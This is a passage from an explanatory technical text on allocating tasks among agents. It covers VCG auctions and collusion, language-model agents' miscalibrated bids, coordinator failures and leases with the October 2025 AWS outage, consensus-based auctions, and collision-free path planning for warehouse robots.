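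Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, or VCG, remove the reason to lie. The coordinator still picks the assignment with the highest reported total value, but each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment of agent i = the others' best total value without i − the others' total value in the chosen assignment

Without R2, R1 would do B and R3 would do A, for a total value of 8 + 7 = 15. With R2 present, R1 and R3 get 8 + 5 = 13, so R2 pays the difference, 2. Removing either R1 or R3 would not increase the total value the other two get, so R1 and R3 pay nothing.

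If R1 now repeats its lie, it gets A, worth 9. The others' reported values fall from 13 to 4 + 5 = 9, so R1 pays 4 and keeps 5. It would have kept 8 by bidding truthfully, so the lie loses it 3, the same amount the team loses. This holds for VCG in general, because an agent's value minus its payment equals the total value of the assignment minus an amount that its own bid can't affect. The agent therefore does best when the total is highest. This makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the other agents do. For a single item, VCG becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

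VCG requires a coordinator that can collect payments and find the optimal allocation. If the coordinator only approximates the optimal allocation in a hard combinatorial auction, truthful bidding may no longer be best.

### The limit for makespan

VCG minimizes total cost, so it may give a poor result when a coordinator wants the last task finished as early as possible. Suppose R1 needs 10 minutes for each of three identical tasks, and R2 and R3 need 11. Giving all three tasks to R1 minimizes total working time, but the last task finishes after 30 minutes. If each robot took one task, the last would finish after 11. As the difference in speed shrinks, the ratio between these finishing times approaches 3, the number of robots.

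In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that for n machines with private processing times, no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee a makespan less than n times the optimum, whatever payments it uses. For years, researchers could prove only small constant lower bounds on this ratio, such as 2.61 and later 3. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved the full conjecture. The limit comes from truthfulness alone, so more computing power would not help.

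If a machine reports shorter times for the tasks it has and longer times for the others, a truthful mechanism must assign it the same tasks. Christodoulou and colleagues used this restriction to construct a bad case for every truthful mechanism with a finite guarantee. In it, a central machine shares one task with each of the n − 1 other machines. The mechanism gives all the shared tasks to the central machine, whose load comes arbitrarily close to n − 1 times what each of the others would need for its own task. Adding a task that only the central machine can do brings the ratio to n.

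Randomizing the mechanism roughly halves the worst-case ratio to the optimum. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, with n machines, a randomized mechanism under which honesty maximizes each machine's expected profit can't guarantee a result better than (n + 1)/2 times the optimum. A known mechanism achieves (n + 5)/2, so the best possible guarantee for ten robots is between 5.5 and 7.5 times the optimum.

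These are worst cases, which arise only when agents' times differ from task to task in ways that are private to the agents. If task sizes are public and only each machine's speed is private, a truthful mechanism can achieve the optimal makespan. The limit doesn't apply to a fleet with one owner, since its robots have no incentive to misreport their times.

### Collusion

VCG protects against an agent that lies alone, but agents can still gain by lying together. In the three-robot example, R2 pays 2 because R3 could have done A for 3. If R3 reports a cost of 5 for A, the assignment stays the same, R2's payment falls to 1, and R3 loses nothing. The two owners can split the saving, which comes entirely out of the coordinator's income.

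Collusion can also lead to a bad assignment. Suppose one agent values two tasks at 10 together and at nothing separately, while two other agents each want a different one of the tasks and value it at 2. If everyone bids honestly, the first agent gets both tasks. If the other two each bid 10, they win, and each pays nothing because the other agents' winning bids would total 10 whether or not it took part. The total value drops from 10 to 4. A single owner could do the same by entering two agents under different names, which is easy when the agents are programs.

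### Language-model agents as bidders

VCG assumes agents know their own costs. Before bidding on a programming task, an agent built on a large language model must estimate whether it can do the task and what the attempt will cost.

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, designed an auction for this situation. Each agent reports its chance of success and its cost. Its score is the value of the task times that chance, minus the cost, and the highest score wins. The winner always pays the runner-up's score, but it receives the value of the task only if an evaluator accepts its work.

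Suppose a task is worth 10 and costs either of two agents 1 to attempt. X succeeds 60% of the time, so its score is 5. Y succeeds 50% of the time, so its score is 4. If Y claims 90%, its score rises to 8 and it wins, but it loses 1 on average by exaggerating, because it receives 10 × 0.5 = 5, pays 5 and spends 1 on the attempt. If Y sincerely believes it will succeed 90% of the time, however, it will submit the same bid, and the weaker agent will get the task. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy given what an agent believes, but they can only limit the damage from false beliefs.

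Such beliefs are often false. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, they offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could fulfill about half. The models' decisions were close to rational given their estimates, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit.

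The gap can be much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with a solved conjecture rated higher than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. That would help one agent choose among tasks, but an auction compares estimates from different agents, so those estimates must be on a common scale.

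Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, measured what happens when they are not. Six models estimated their chance of success and their use of tokens, the units of text that determine the price of a run, on 93 software tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan turned the estimates into break-even bids:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the stated chance of success and the penalty for failure is $2. In each simulated auction, a model won if its bid was below a random limit between $0 and $1. Three of the models solved exactly the same share of tasks.

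| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |

At these averages, and ignoring token costs, the formula gives a bid of about $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2, the latter above the highest possible limit. An accurate bid would have been about $0.48 for both. GPT-5.2 lost nearly every auction because it underestimated its own ability, so the problem is not always overconfidence. The token estimates were even less accurate. Gemini estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens and used about 56,000.

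Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models compete for 50 tasks. The market solved 23, compared with 27 when a central router, a single model, read the task descriptions and picked a worker for each. An earlier run of the same market solved 29, so this difference is within run-to-run variation. When each model saw a summary of its past success rate and usual error before bidding, the market solved 28.

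Competition makes errors in the bids more harmful. If three agents would each succeed 60% of the time but estimate 50%, 60% and 90%, the auction picks the one that estimated 90%, so it favours agents that overestimate themselves. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) found this effect when agents bid their own confidence for steps of a larger problem. With unadjusted bids, the auction did worse than a single model on four of five benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, it scored 49.3% against the single model's 53.3%. When each agent's confidence was corrected using its past results on similar tasks, the auction beat the single model on all five benchmarks, scoring 55.3% on MathVision. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points on scientific programming, which differed from the tasks used for the correction.

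Other designs rely less on what agents report about themselves. In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts the agents' costs and quality before it runs the auction, so the coordinator again does much of the estimating. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four models of different sizes bid with short plans instead of probabilities. All four models scored every plan, and the auction weighed these scores against a cost estimated from the plan's length and the model's price. Models cheaper than the provisional winner could then revise their plans after seeing examples from past auctions. The method cost 35% less than always using the largest model and raised the share of solved tasks from 63.8% to 67.3% in search and from 58.4% to 61.1% in programming. Preparing and judging the plans used less than 1% of the total computation.

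Agents can also learn their bids from experience. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which an agent buys a half-finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. On a news research task, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single agent using the same small model succeeded 48.4% of the time, and one using a larger model, at about ten times the cost, succeeded 78.8% of the time.

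Gemp and colleagues simulated a market with a chain of translators. When each step had only one agent, bidders offered almost nothing, so the agents before them couldn't cover their costs and the whole chain collapsed. With four competitors per step, the market kept going under every bidding method they tried. They left collusion to future work.

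## When the coordinator fails: backups and auctions without an auctioneer

An assignment table and an ordinary auction both need one machine, the coordinator, to collect the numbers and announce the result, which makes it a single point of failure. Engineers can keep spare coordinators ready to take over, or they can have the agents run the auction themselves.

### How coordinators fail

The simplest failure is a crash. Suppose the coordinator stops just after sending R1 to B, R2 to A and R3 to C. The robots finish these tasks and then stand idle, even if new tasks arrive, and if R2 breaks down on the way, no other robot takes over A. Brooker (2019), an engineer at the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes designing for "static stability", a system's ability to keep operating as best it can when coordination fails. Robots that finish their last assignment have some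 of this stability, unlike robots that stop as soon as they lose the coordinator's signal.

An overloaded coordinator still runs but falls behind. Agents that get no answer send their requests again, which lengthens the queue. Brooker points out that many systems have two stable states, one normal and one overloaded, so a system may stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. One remedy is to do the same amount of coordination whatever the load, so that busy periods add no work. For example, a coordinator could recompute the whole table every five seconds even when nothing has changed, though much of that work would be wasted.

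Engineers can also limit how many agents one failure affects. Vitillo suggests splitting a system into partitions, each with its own leader, though this adds complexity. If a warehouse has four zones, each with its own coordinator, one coordinator's crash stops only a quarter of the robots. But a free robot in one zone can't easily take a task in another.

Messages can fail to arrive even when the coordinator and all the robots are working. The coordinator can't tell a robot that is out of radio range from one that has broken down. If R2 goes silent on its way to A, the coordinator can send R1 there, but this duplicates the task if R2 is still moving. If the coordinator waits and R2 has broken down, nobody does A. The coordinator can use a time limit to decide when to send R1, but it still won't know whether R2 has broken down. Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks shared between computers,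 calls timeouts "just a guess that something is wrong".

A coordinator that works from wrong data may be harder to catch than one that has stopped. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a case from October 2025. The company's customer-support site relied on a subsystem for account data and was designed to bypass it if it failed to respond properly. During the outage, the subsystem returned invalid data instead of failing outright, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

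Finally, an attacker who breaks into the coordinator alone can direct every agent, which is one objection to concentrating so much authority in one place. Spare copies don't help against this, because each copy that can give orders is another machine to attack.

### Standby copies and leases

A standby is a second coordinator that waits to take over if the leader, the coordinator currently in charge, fails. It must detect the failure and have an up-to-date record of who is doing what.

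The usual way to detect a missing leader is a lease, a permission to lead that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on clusters of computers, relies on leases for this purpose. According to Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election*, the lease is a small shared record that names the current leader and gives the time of its last renewal and the length of the lease. A standby may claim the leadership when

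current time > last renewal + length of lease

and it should wait for a short grace period on top of that. If several standbys try at once, only one succeeds, because each attempt refers to a particular version of the record and the first successful claim changes the version.

Suppose a coordinator renews its 15-second lease at noon and crashes two seconds later. The standby can't take over until 15 seconds past noon, so the robots go without a coordinator for at least 13 seconds. A three-second lease would shorten that minimum to one second, but any interruption longer than three seconds would make a healthy coordinator lose its role.

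The lease record needs protection too, since storing it on one server would create a new single point of failure. Systems therefore keep such records on several servers, which use a consensus algorithm to stay in agreement. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a common choice designed to be easier to understand than its predecessor, Paxos. The servers elect a leader, which records every command in a log and copies the log to the others. In a fleet, an entry might be "task 14 goes to R2", so a new coordinator could look up what the old one had decided.

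Raft divides time into numbered terms. A server that receives no messages from the leader for a while raises the term number, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. It becomes leader if it gets votes from a majority of the servers. Any two majorities have at least one server in common, and no server votes twice in the same term, so a term can't have two leaders. *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of lecture slides, adds that servers answer a message from an earlier term with an error.

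A group of five servers can still elect a leader after any two fail. If a broken link separates three of them from the other two, the three keep working and the two stop accepting commands. This keeps the log consistent, but robots that can reach only the smaller group get no new orders.

### Two coordinators at once

An expired lease lets the standby start but doesn't stop the old leader. Kleppmann describes how a computer can keep acting under a lease it has lost. Programs sometimes pause, for instance while the system clears unused memory, and some of these pauses have lasted minutes. When the program resumes, it continues where it stopped, with no sign that time has passed. Checking the lease before each action doesn't solve this, because the program may pause between the check and the action. Messages can also arrive late. In one incident at the software site GitHub, the network delayed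 packets by about 90 seconds.

In the three-robot example, this brings back the conflict the coordinator was meant to prevent. The first coordinator computes the usual assignment, R1 to B, R2 to A and R3 to C, but pauses before sending R2's order. Its lease expires and the standby takes over. By now a pallet has blocked R1's aisle to B, so the standby sends R1 to A and R2 to B. Then the first coordinator resumes and sends R2 the old order to do A. R1 and R2 both drive to A, and nobody does B. Each coordinator had assigned every task to exactly one robot, but R1 followed the standby's order while R2 followed the first coordinator's.

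Kleppmann recommends a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a new holder gets the lease. In his example, the first client gets the number 33 and pauses, and the second gets 34 and writes to a storage server. When the first client resumes and tries to write with 33, the storage server rejects the write because it has already received 34. Because the receiver checks the number, this works even if the old leader still operates as if it holds the lease. If every order in the fleet carried such a number, R2 would ignore the late order to go to A.

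This works less well for a fleet than for one storage server, because each robot remembers only the numbers it has received itself. If the standby's order to R2 got lost, R2 has not received 34 and will still accept 33. To avoid this, the standby can wait for each robot to confirm the new number before giving that robot's task to another. But a broken robot never confirms, so the standby must again guess whether it is safe to reassign the task.

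Real systems often fall short of even the basic remedy. Kubernetes' documentation describes leases as a way to ensure that only one instance of a component runs at any time, but the notes for its leader-election library on pkg.go.dev (2024) state that the library does not guarantee that only one client acts as leader. The library tolerates clocks that show different times, but not clocks that run at very different speeds. Medworth (2025), in *Leader Election*, illustrates fencing with a serious outage at Google and notes that the engineers had thought the service was "doing everything right".

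Majority voting doesn't reliably prevent conflict if the votes expire by the clock. Kleppmann raises this objection to Redlock, which grants a lock to whichever client obtains it from most of five servers. Suppose client 1 holds the lock on servers A, B and C. If the clock on C jumps forward, C drops the lock early, and client 2 can then obtain it from C, D and E, so both clients have a majority. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, which Kleppmann says contains good points but did not change his conclusion.

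How much of this protection a system needs depends on how much harm a conflict would do. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, where a failure duplicates work, from locks for correctness, where a failure corrupts data. For efficiency, he recommends a single simple lock server and a note that it will occasionally fail. A lock that keeps two robots from fetching the same box is for efficiency, while one that keeps two programs from overwriting the same file is for correctness.

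### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The failure that began late on October 19, 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region arose between components that AWS had duplicated for safety. Clients reach DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on, through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. These addresses change constantly, so software manages them. One program, the Planner, periodically writes a plan that lists the machines each name should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate parts of the region so that updates continue if one is lost.

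Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. According to AWS, events then unfolded as follows:

1. One Enactor passed this check and began its updates, but unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
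4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and every network address for the database in that region disappeared.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

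AWS meant all three Enactors to be active, so they were not rival leaders. But the first one made the mistake Kleppmann warns about by checking once and acting much later. Each update was a transaction, which kept the Enactors from mixing parts of two plans but did not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. If the directory had compared plan numbers at each write, as the storage server does with fencing tokens, it would presumably have refused the old plan. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning it on again.

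The database's return overloaded the program that manages AWS's physical servers. This program holds a lease on each server and must renew it every few minutes, which it couldn't do without DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them across the whole fleet, but this took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program still made no progress after the original fault was gone, which fits Brooker's description of a second stable state. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began to limit new work and restart the managing machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

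During the outage, customers could not start new virtual machines, but those already running stayed up throughout because they could run without the manager. Robots can similarly finish their last assignment without a coordinator.

Later that morning an automatic backup mechanism made the problem worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, test those machines and remove any that fail. New machines failed the test because their network settings had not arrived yet, then passed it, then failed again. These changing results overloaded the testing system and triggered automatic failovers, which took working machines out of service until engineers switched the failovers off. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

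### An auction without an auctioneer

With standby coordinators, one machine is still in charge at a time. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the coordinator and gives its work to the agents. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard of for each task and which agent made it. All agents update their lists by the same rules, so the lists end up the same.

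The simpler of the two methods in the paper, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), gives each agent at most one task. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it has seen for each task, and the algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each agent without a task finds the tasks it values above the listed bid, and bids its value on the one it values most. In the second, agents exchange lists with the neighbors they can reach and keep the higher bid for each task. An agent that has been outbid gives up its task and bids again in the next round.

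In the three-robot example, R1 values tasks A, B and C at 9, 8 and 1; R2 values them at 8, 4 and 2; and R3 values them at 7, 3 and 5. If all three robots can hear each other, they finish in two rounds.

| Round | R1 | R2 | R3 | Every list after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 9 on A | Bids 8 on A | Bids 7 on A | A: R1 for 9 |
| 2 | Keeps A | Bids 4 on B | Bids 5 on C | A: R1 for 9, B: R2 for 4, C: R3 for 5 |

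This is the greedy assignment again, with a total value of 18 against an optimum of 21. Bertsekas's auction did better because R2 could raise the price of A until R1 stopped bidding for it, but in CBAA a robot bids only what the task is worth to it. R2 can't bid more than 8 for A, and the lists don't show that B is worth almost as much to R1 as A.

The robots don't all need direct contact with each other. Suppose R1 and R3 can each hear only R2. In the first exchange, R3 learns of R2's bid of 8 on A, so it gives up A and chooses C. One round later, R2 passes on R1's bid of 9 to R3. The assignment is the same, but the lists take longer to match.

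### Bundles of tasks

The second method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), lets each agent plan several tasks ahead. An agent keeps a bundle, which lists its tasks in the order it added them, and a path, which lists them in the order it will do them. To decide what to add next, it calculates each task's marginal gain:

cᵢⱼ(bᵢ) = maxₙ Sᵢ(pᵢ ⊕ₙ j) − Sᵢ(pᵢ)

Here bᵢ is agent i's bundle, pᵢ is its path, Sᵢ is the score of a path, and pᵢ ⊕ₙ j is the path with task j inserted after the nth stop. The agent tries task j at every position in its path, keeps the best position, and bids the resulting increase in its score. It adds the task with the largest increase among those where its bid would beat the highest bid for that task in its list. It repeats this until its bundle is full or no such task remains.

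In the corridor example, parcel P is at 5 meters and Q is at 14, and R2 starts at 9 meters and moves one meter per second. Each parcel scores 20 minus the number of seconds until a robot reaches it. R2 would gain 16 from P and 15 from Q, so it adds P first. If it visits Q after P, it reaches Q after 13 seconds and gains 7. If it visits Q before P, it gains 15 from Q but loses 10 by reaching P ten seconds later, for a net gain of 5. So it puts Q after P and bids 7 on it.

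Now suppose that R1 starts at 4 meters, can carry only one parcel, and bids 19 on P. When the robots exchange lists, R2 loses P. It must also release Q, although no robot has outbid it for Q, because its bid of 7 assumed a detour to P. R2 can now drive straight to Q, so it bids 15. If it had left its bid at 7, a robot bidding 10 could have taken Q. In general, an agent that loses a task also releases every task it added afterwards. It keeps the tasks it added earlier, because their bids didn't depend on the lost one.

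Releases complicate the exchange of lists. In CBAA the higher bid always wins, but in CBBA a third agent may still be passing on a high bid that its owner has withdrawn. Agents therefore also exchange timestamps showing how recent their information about each of the others is. Based on these timestamps and on whom each side lists as the winner, the receiver copies the sender's entry, clears its own or leaves its own unchanged.

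Choi and colleagues prove that this process ends in an assignment without conflicts if the scores have diminishing marginal gain:

cᵢⱼ(bᵢ) ≥ cᵢⱼ(bᵢ ⊕ b)

for every task j and every set of further tasks b. In words, a task must never become more valuable to an agent because it has taken on others. In the corridor, Q fell from 15 to 7 once R2 had added P, which satisfies the condition. Suppose instead that each parcel scored 20 minus the extra distance, and R1 started at 0 and could carry both. Q would be worth 6 to R1 alone but 11 once it had P, since it would already be partway there. If R1 then lost P, its bid of 11 would have been too high, and another robot might have stayed away from Q because of it. With scores like these, agents can go on claiming and releasing the same tasks forever.

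If the condition holds, agents update in step and every agent can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries, the process ends within

D × min(Nₜ, Nₐ × L)

rounds. D is the largest number of links between any two agents, Nₜ the number of tasks, Nₐ the number of agents and L the maximum length of a bundle. For three robots in a line with three tasks and one task each, the limit is 2 × 3 = 6.

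The result matches that of a central greedy algorithm, and with accurate information its total score is at least half of the best possible. It can be close to half. If R1 scores 10 for A and 9.9 for B, and R2 scores 9.9 for A and 0 for B, R1 takes A and the total is 10, whereas giving B to R1 and A to R2 would total 19.8.

The agents need to agree only on the bids, and they can disagree about the facts behind those bids. If only R1 knows that a pallet blocks its aisle to B, it lowers its bid on B, and the others don't need to know why. As with a coordinator, poor information can make the assignment worse but doesn't produce two winners for one task.

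### Limits of the guarantee, and variants

The half-of-optimum guarantee applies to maximizing scores, not to minimizing total travel. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, compared CBBA with exact solutions in 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots. They divided the shortest possible total distance by the distance each method needed. CBBA's median ratio was 81 to 84%, depending on team size. Their variant, in which robots bid on groups of neighboring tasks and can take over or split each other's groups, reached about 97%. All robots in these tests could communicate directly.

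Another variant, asynchronous CBBA (ACBBA), doesn't require agents to update in step. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) presents a variant for tasks whose value depends on whether another agent has taken a related task, such as opening a door before a second robot enters. An agent can bid optimistically, before anyone has claimed the related task, or pessimistically, only once somebody has.

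Constantly exchanging lists also uses a lot of radio time. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026), robots negotiate mainly when something important changes, such as when a robot finishes or fails at a task or finds an urgent new one. A fallback timer also starts negotiations from time to time, and does so more often when the robots are in frequent conflict. In simulations, this often cut network traffic by a factor of about ten, while the team completed about as many tasks as with methods that communicate heavily.

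Robots in a consensus auction also have trouble telling a silent robot from a broken one. If R1 wins A with a bid of 9 and then breaks down, the other robots' lists still show R1 as the winner, so none of them goes to A. The robots need a rule that cancels the bids of any robot they haven't heard from for some time, which is in effect a lease. But if R1 is only out of range, canceling its bid sends a second robot to A.

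Consensus auctions differ most clearly from Raft when the network splits. In Raft, the smaller group stops, so the log stays consistent. In a consensus auction, each group settles on its own assignment and keeps working, so both may cover the same tasks. Duplicating some work is usually better than stopping when robots handle parcels, but it may not be when agents edit a shared file.

Removing the coordinator also doesn't protect a team against a dishonest member. An agent that bids 1,000 on every task it can hold will win them all, and the other agents won't take those tasks even if it never does them. Raft similarly assumes that servers may stop but don't send false information.

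### What happens when messages get lost

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran the largest comparison of how methods without a coordinator perform on a bad network. They tested six methods in simulations where four robots had to visit ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid without obstacles. Every method ran on the same 500 arrangements of targets, each under 25 communication conditions. One condition had perfect delivery, and the other 24 combined eight levels of severity with three kinds of disturbance: independent losses, losses in bursts, and signals that weaken with distance. Some methods ran twice, once with settings that minimize the longest route and once with settings that minimize total travel, which made 112,500 runs in all.

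CBAA and ACBBA were two of the six. In Performance Impact (PI), a robot claims tasks according to how much each one adds to its route, and a robot that loses a task keeps the later ones and recalculates them. In Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC), each robot plans for itself and for the teammates whose behavior it can predict, then exchanges claims to correct errors. In DMCHBA, a distributed form of the Hungarian algorithm, every robot solves the whole assignment problem itself and carries out its own part. In the decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA), each robot keeps a set of complete team plans, improves them by recombining and randomly changing them, and shares parts of the better ones.

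In a separate test that measured agreement more directly, the robots stood still and negotiated a complete plan for up to 500 rounds. Lott and Honary called a plan viable if it included every target exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. They left out CBAA, which can't plan several targets at once, and ran 100 trials per condition for each of the other five methods.

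| Method | Stable, perfect delivery | Viable, half of messages lost | Stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACBBA | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| DGA | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| PI | 70 | 18 | 3 |

DMCHBA succeeded because it sends no messages, so message loss could not affect it. Every robot had the same data on target locations and starting positions and ran the same calculation on it, so all arrived at the same plan. HIPC does send messages, but its robots also began by predicting what their teammates would do. Because they had identical information, these predictions were probably right from the start, and few of the lost messages would have mattered. ACBBA and PI depend on exchanging messages. They often found a complete plan and then lost it, because a robot that missed a message kept acting on an outdated claim.

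DGA usually failed earlier. In this test, a robot could adopt a teammate's plan only after receiving every piece of it. If a plan is sent in three pieces and half of all messages are lost, all three arrive on the first attempt one time in eight. Larger plans did worse. With 25 or 50 targets, DGA found no viable plan even when only a quarter of the messages were lost.

The perfect scores therefore depend on the robots having identical information. Suppose R2 has seen the pallet in R1's aisle to B, but R1 has not. R1's table assigns B to R1 and A to R2, while R2's table assigns A to R1 and B to R2. Both robots go to B, leaving A undone. In a consensus auction, the robots would compare their bids on B and one would give way. But an auction, unlike identical calculation, does not cope with lost messages.

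The main experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Here the robots moved and sent their positions over the unreliable network, so their tables could differ. Averaged over the 24 disturbed conditions, DMCHBA's robots made 1.71 visits per mission to targets a teammate had already reached, compared with 1.35 for HIPC and DGA. But DMCHBA's longest route was only slightly longer than the best.

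| Method | Longest route, steps | Total travel, steps | Messages per step, longest-route settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 |

DGA did best on the longest route, although it had almost never agreed on a full plan at 50% loss in the other test. Robots on a mission don't need to agree on a full plan in advance. They choose a few targets, move, and repair the plan as they learn more, so a missed message usually adds travel instead of stopping the team. DGA also needs by far the most computation. With perfect message delivery and ten targets, its allocation took 9.6 seconds of processor time per mission, compared with 0.025 seconds for DMCHBA.

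Before each move in these simulations, a robot announced the square it intended to enter, and these announcements always arrived, though with a delay. The robots could therefore avoid collisions even when 70% of their other messages were lost. A real radio failure would probably affect both kinds of message, so the results apply to the division of tasks and provide little evidence about whether the robots would move safely. The comparison also didn't include a central coordinator, so it doesn't test how well one that repeats its orders until the robots confirm them would have performed on the same network.

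Robots can stall even when every message arrives. In a follow-up study, *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated missions in which tasks arrived along the way and robots had to wait while their processors worked out the next assignment. No messages were lost, but 59 of the 750 ACBBA missions reached a limit for runs without progress. When the same calculations took no simulated time, every mission finished.

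The follow-up also tested announcing new tasks to robots in groups of four instead of one at a time, to save computation. When new tasks were rare, grouping made them wait an average of 20 to 24 seconds longer for a robot. But on a much weaker processor, grouping cut computing time by 60% across four matched missions with HIPC, and the robots served tasks 39% sooner because they had been losing more time to recalculation than they lost by waiting.

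## Collisions and deadlocks between agents with different tasks

Even a perfect task assignment doesn't determine which robot uses which stretch of floor, or when. Suppose R1 must carry a box from the west room of a warehouse to the east room, and R2 must carry another box the opposite way. The rooms are connected only by a door one robot wide. If both robots take their shortest routes, they block each other at the door, like the pair on Altmann and colleagues' second board.

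Multi-agent path finding is the problem of planning routes that avoid collisions. In the standard version, the floor is a grid of cells, and at each time step a robot either moves to a neighboring cell or waits. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines two basic conflicts. In a vertex conflict, two robots occupy the same cell at the same step. In an edge conflict, two robots in neighboring cells swap places in one step, so they would drive through each other. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) adds stricter definitions, including the "following conflict", in which a robot enters a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier.

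If each robot has a single goal, the planner usually minimizes total travel time or makespan, the time until the last robot arrives. In the lifelong version, robots receive a new goal whenever they reach one, and the planner aims for high throughput, meaning many goals reached in a given time. Finding the best plan is NP-hard.

### Reserving cells in advance

Suppose each room is a column of three cells, W1 to W3 in the west and E1 to E3 in the east, and the door is a single cell between W2 and E2. R1 must go from W1 to E3, and R2 from E1 to W3. Each robot's shortest path takes four steps, but if both start at the same time and follow these paths, they will both be in the door at step 2.

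In prioritized planning, the robots' paths are planned one at a time, and each new path must avoid the earlier ones. The planner keeps a reservation table that lists which robot has which cell at which step. If R1 goes first, the planning runs as follows:

1. R1 gets its shortest path, which reserves W2 at step 1, the door at step 2, E2 at step 3 and E3 from step 4 on.
2. The planner searches for R2's path over combinations of cell and time. R2 could reach E2 at step 1, but R1 has the door at step 2.
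3. R2 could wait in E2 and enter the door at step 3, but it would then swap cells with R1.
4. R1 has E2 at step 3, so R2 can't use it again until step 4. R2 therefore waits in E1, follows R1 into E2 at step 4 and reaches W3 at step 7.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | R1 | | | | | | | |
| W2 | | R1 | | | | | R2 | |
| W3 | | | | | | | | R2 |
| Door | | | R1 | | | R2 | | |
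| E1 | R2 | R2 | R2 | R2 | | | | |
| E2 | | | | R1 | R2 | | | |
| E3 | | | | | R1 | R1 | R1 | R1 |

R2 loses three steps, or four if the planner also forbids following. *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) works through a similar crossing, in which a four-step plan makes the agents swap cells, a five-step plan leaves only a following conflict, and a six-step plan has no conflict.

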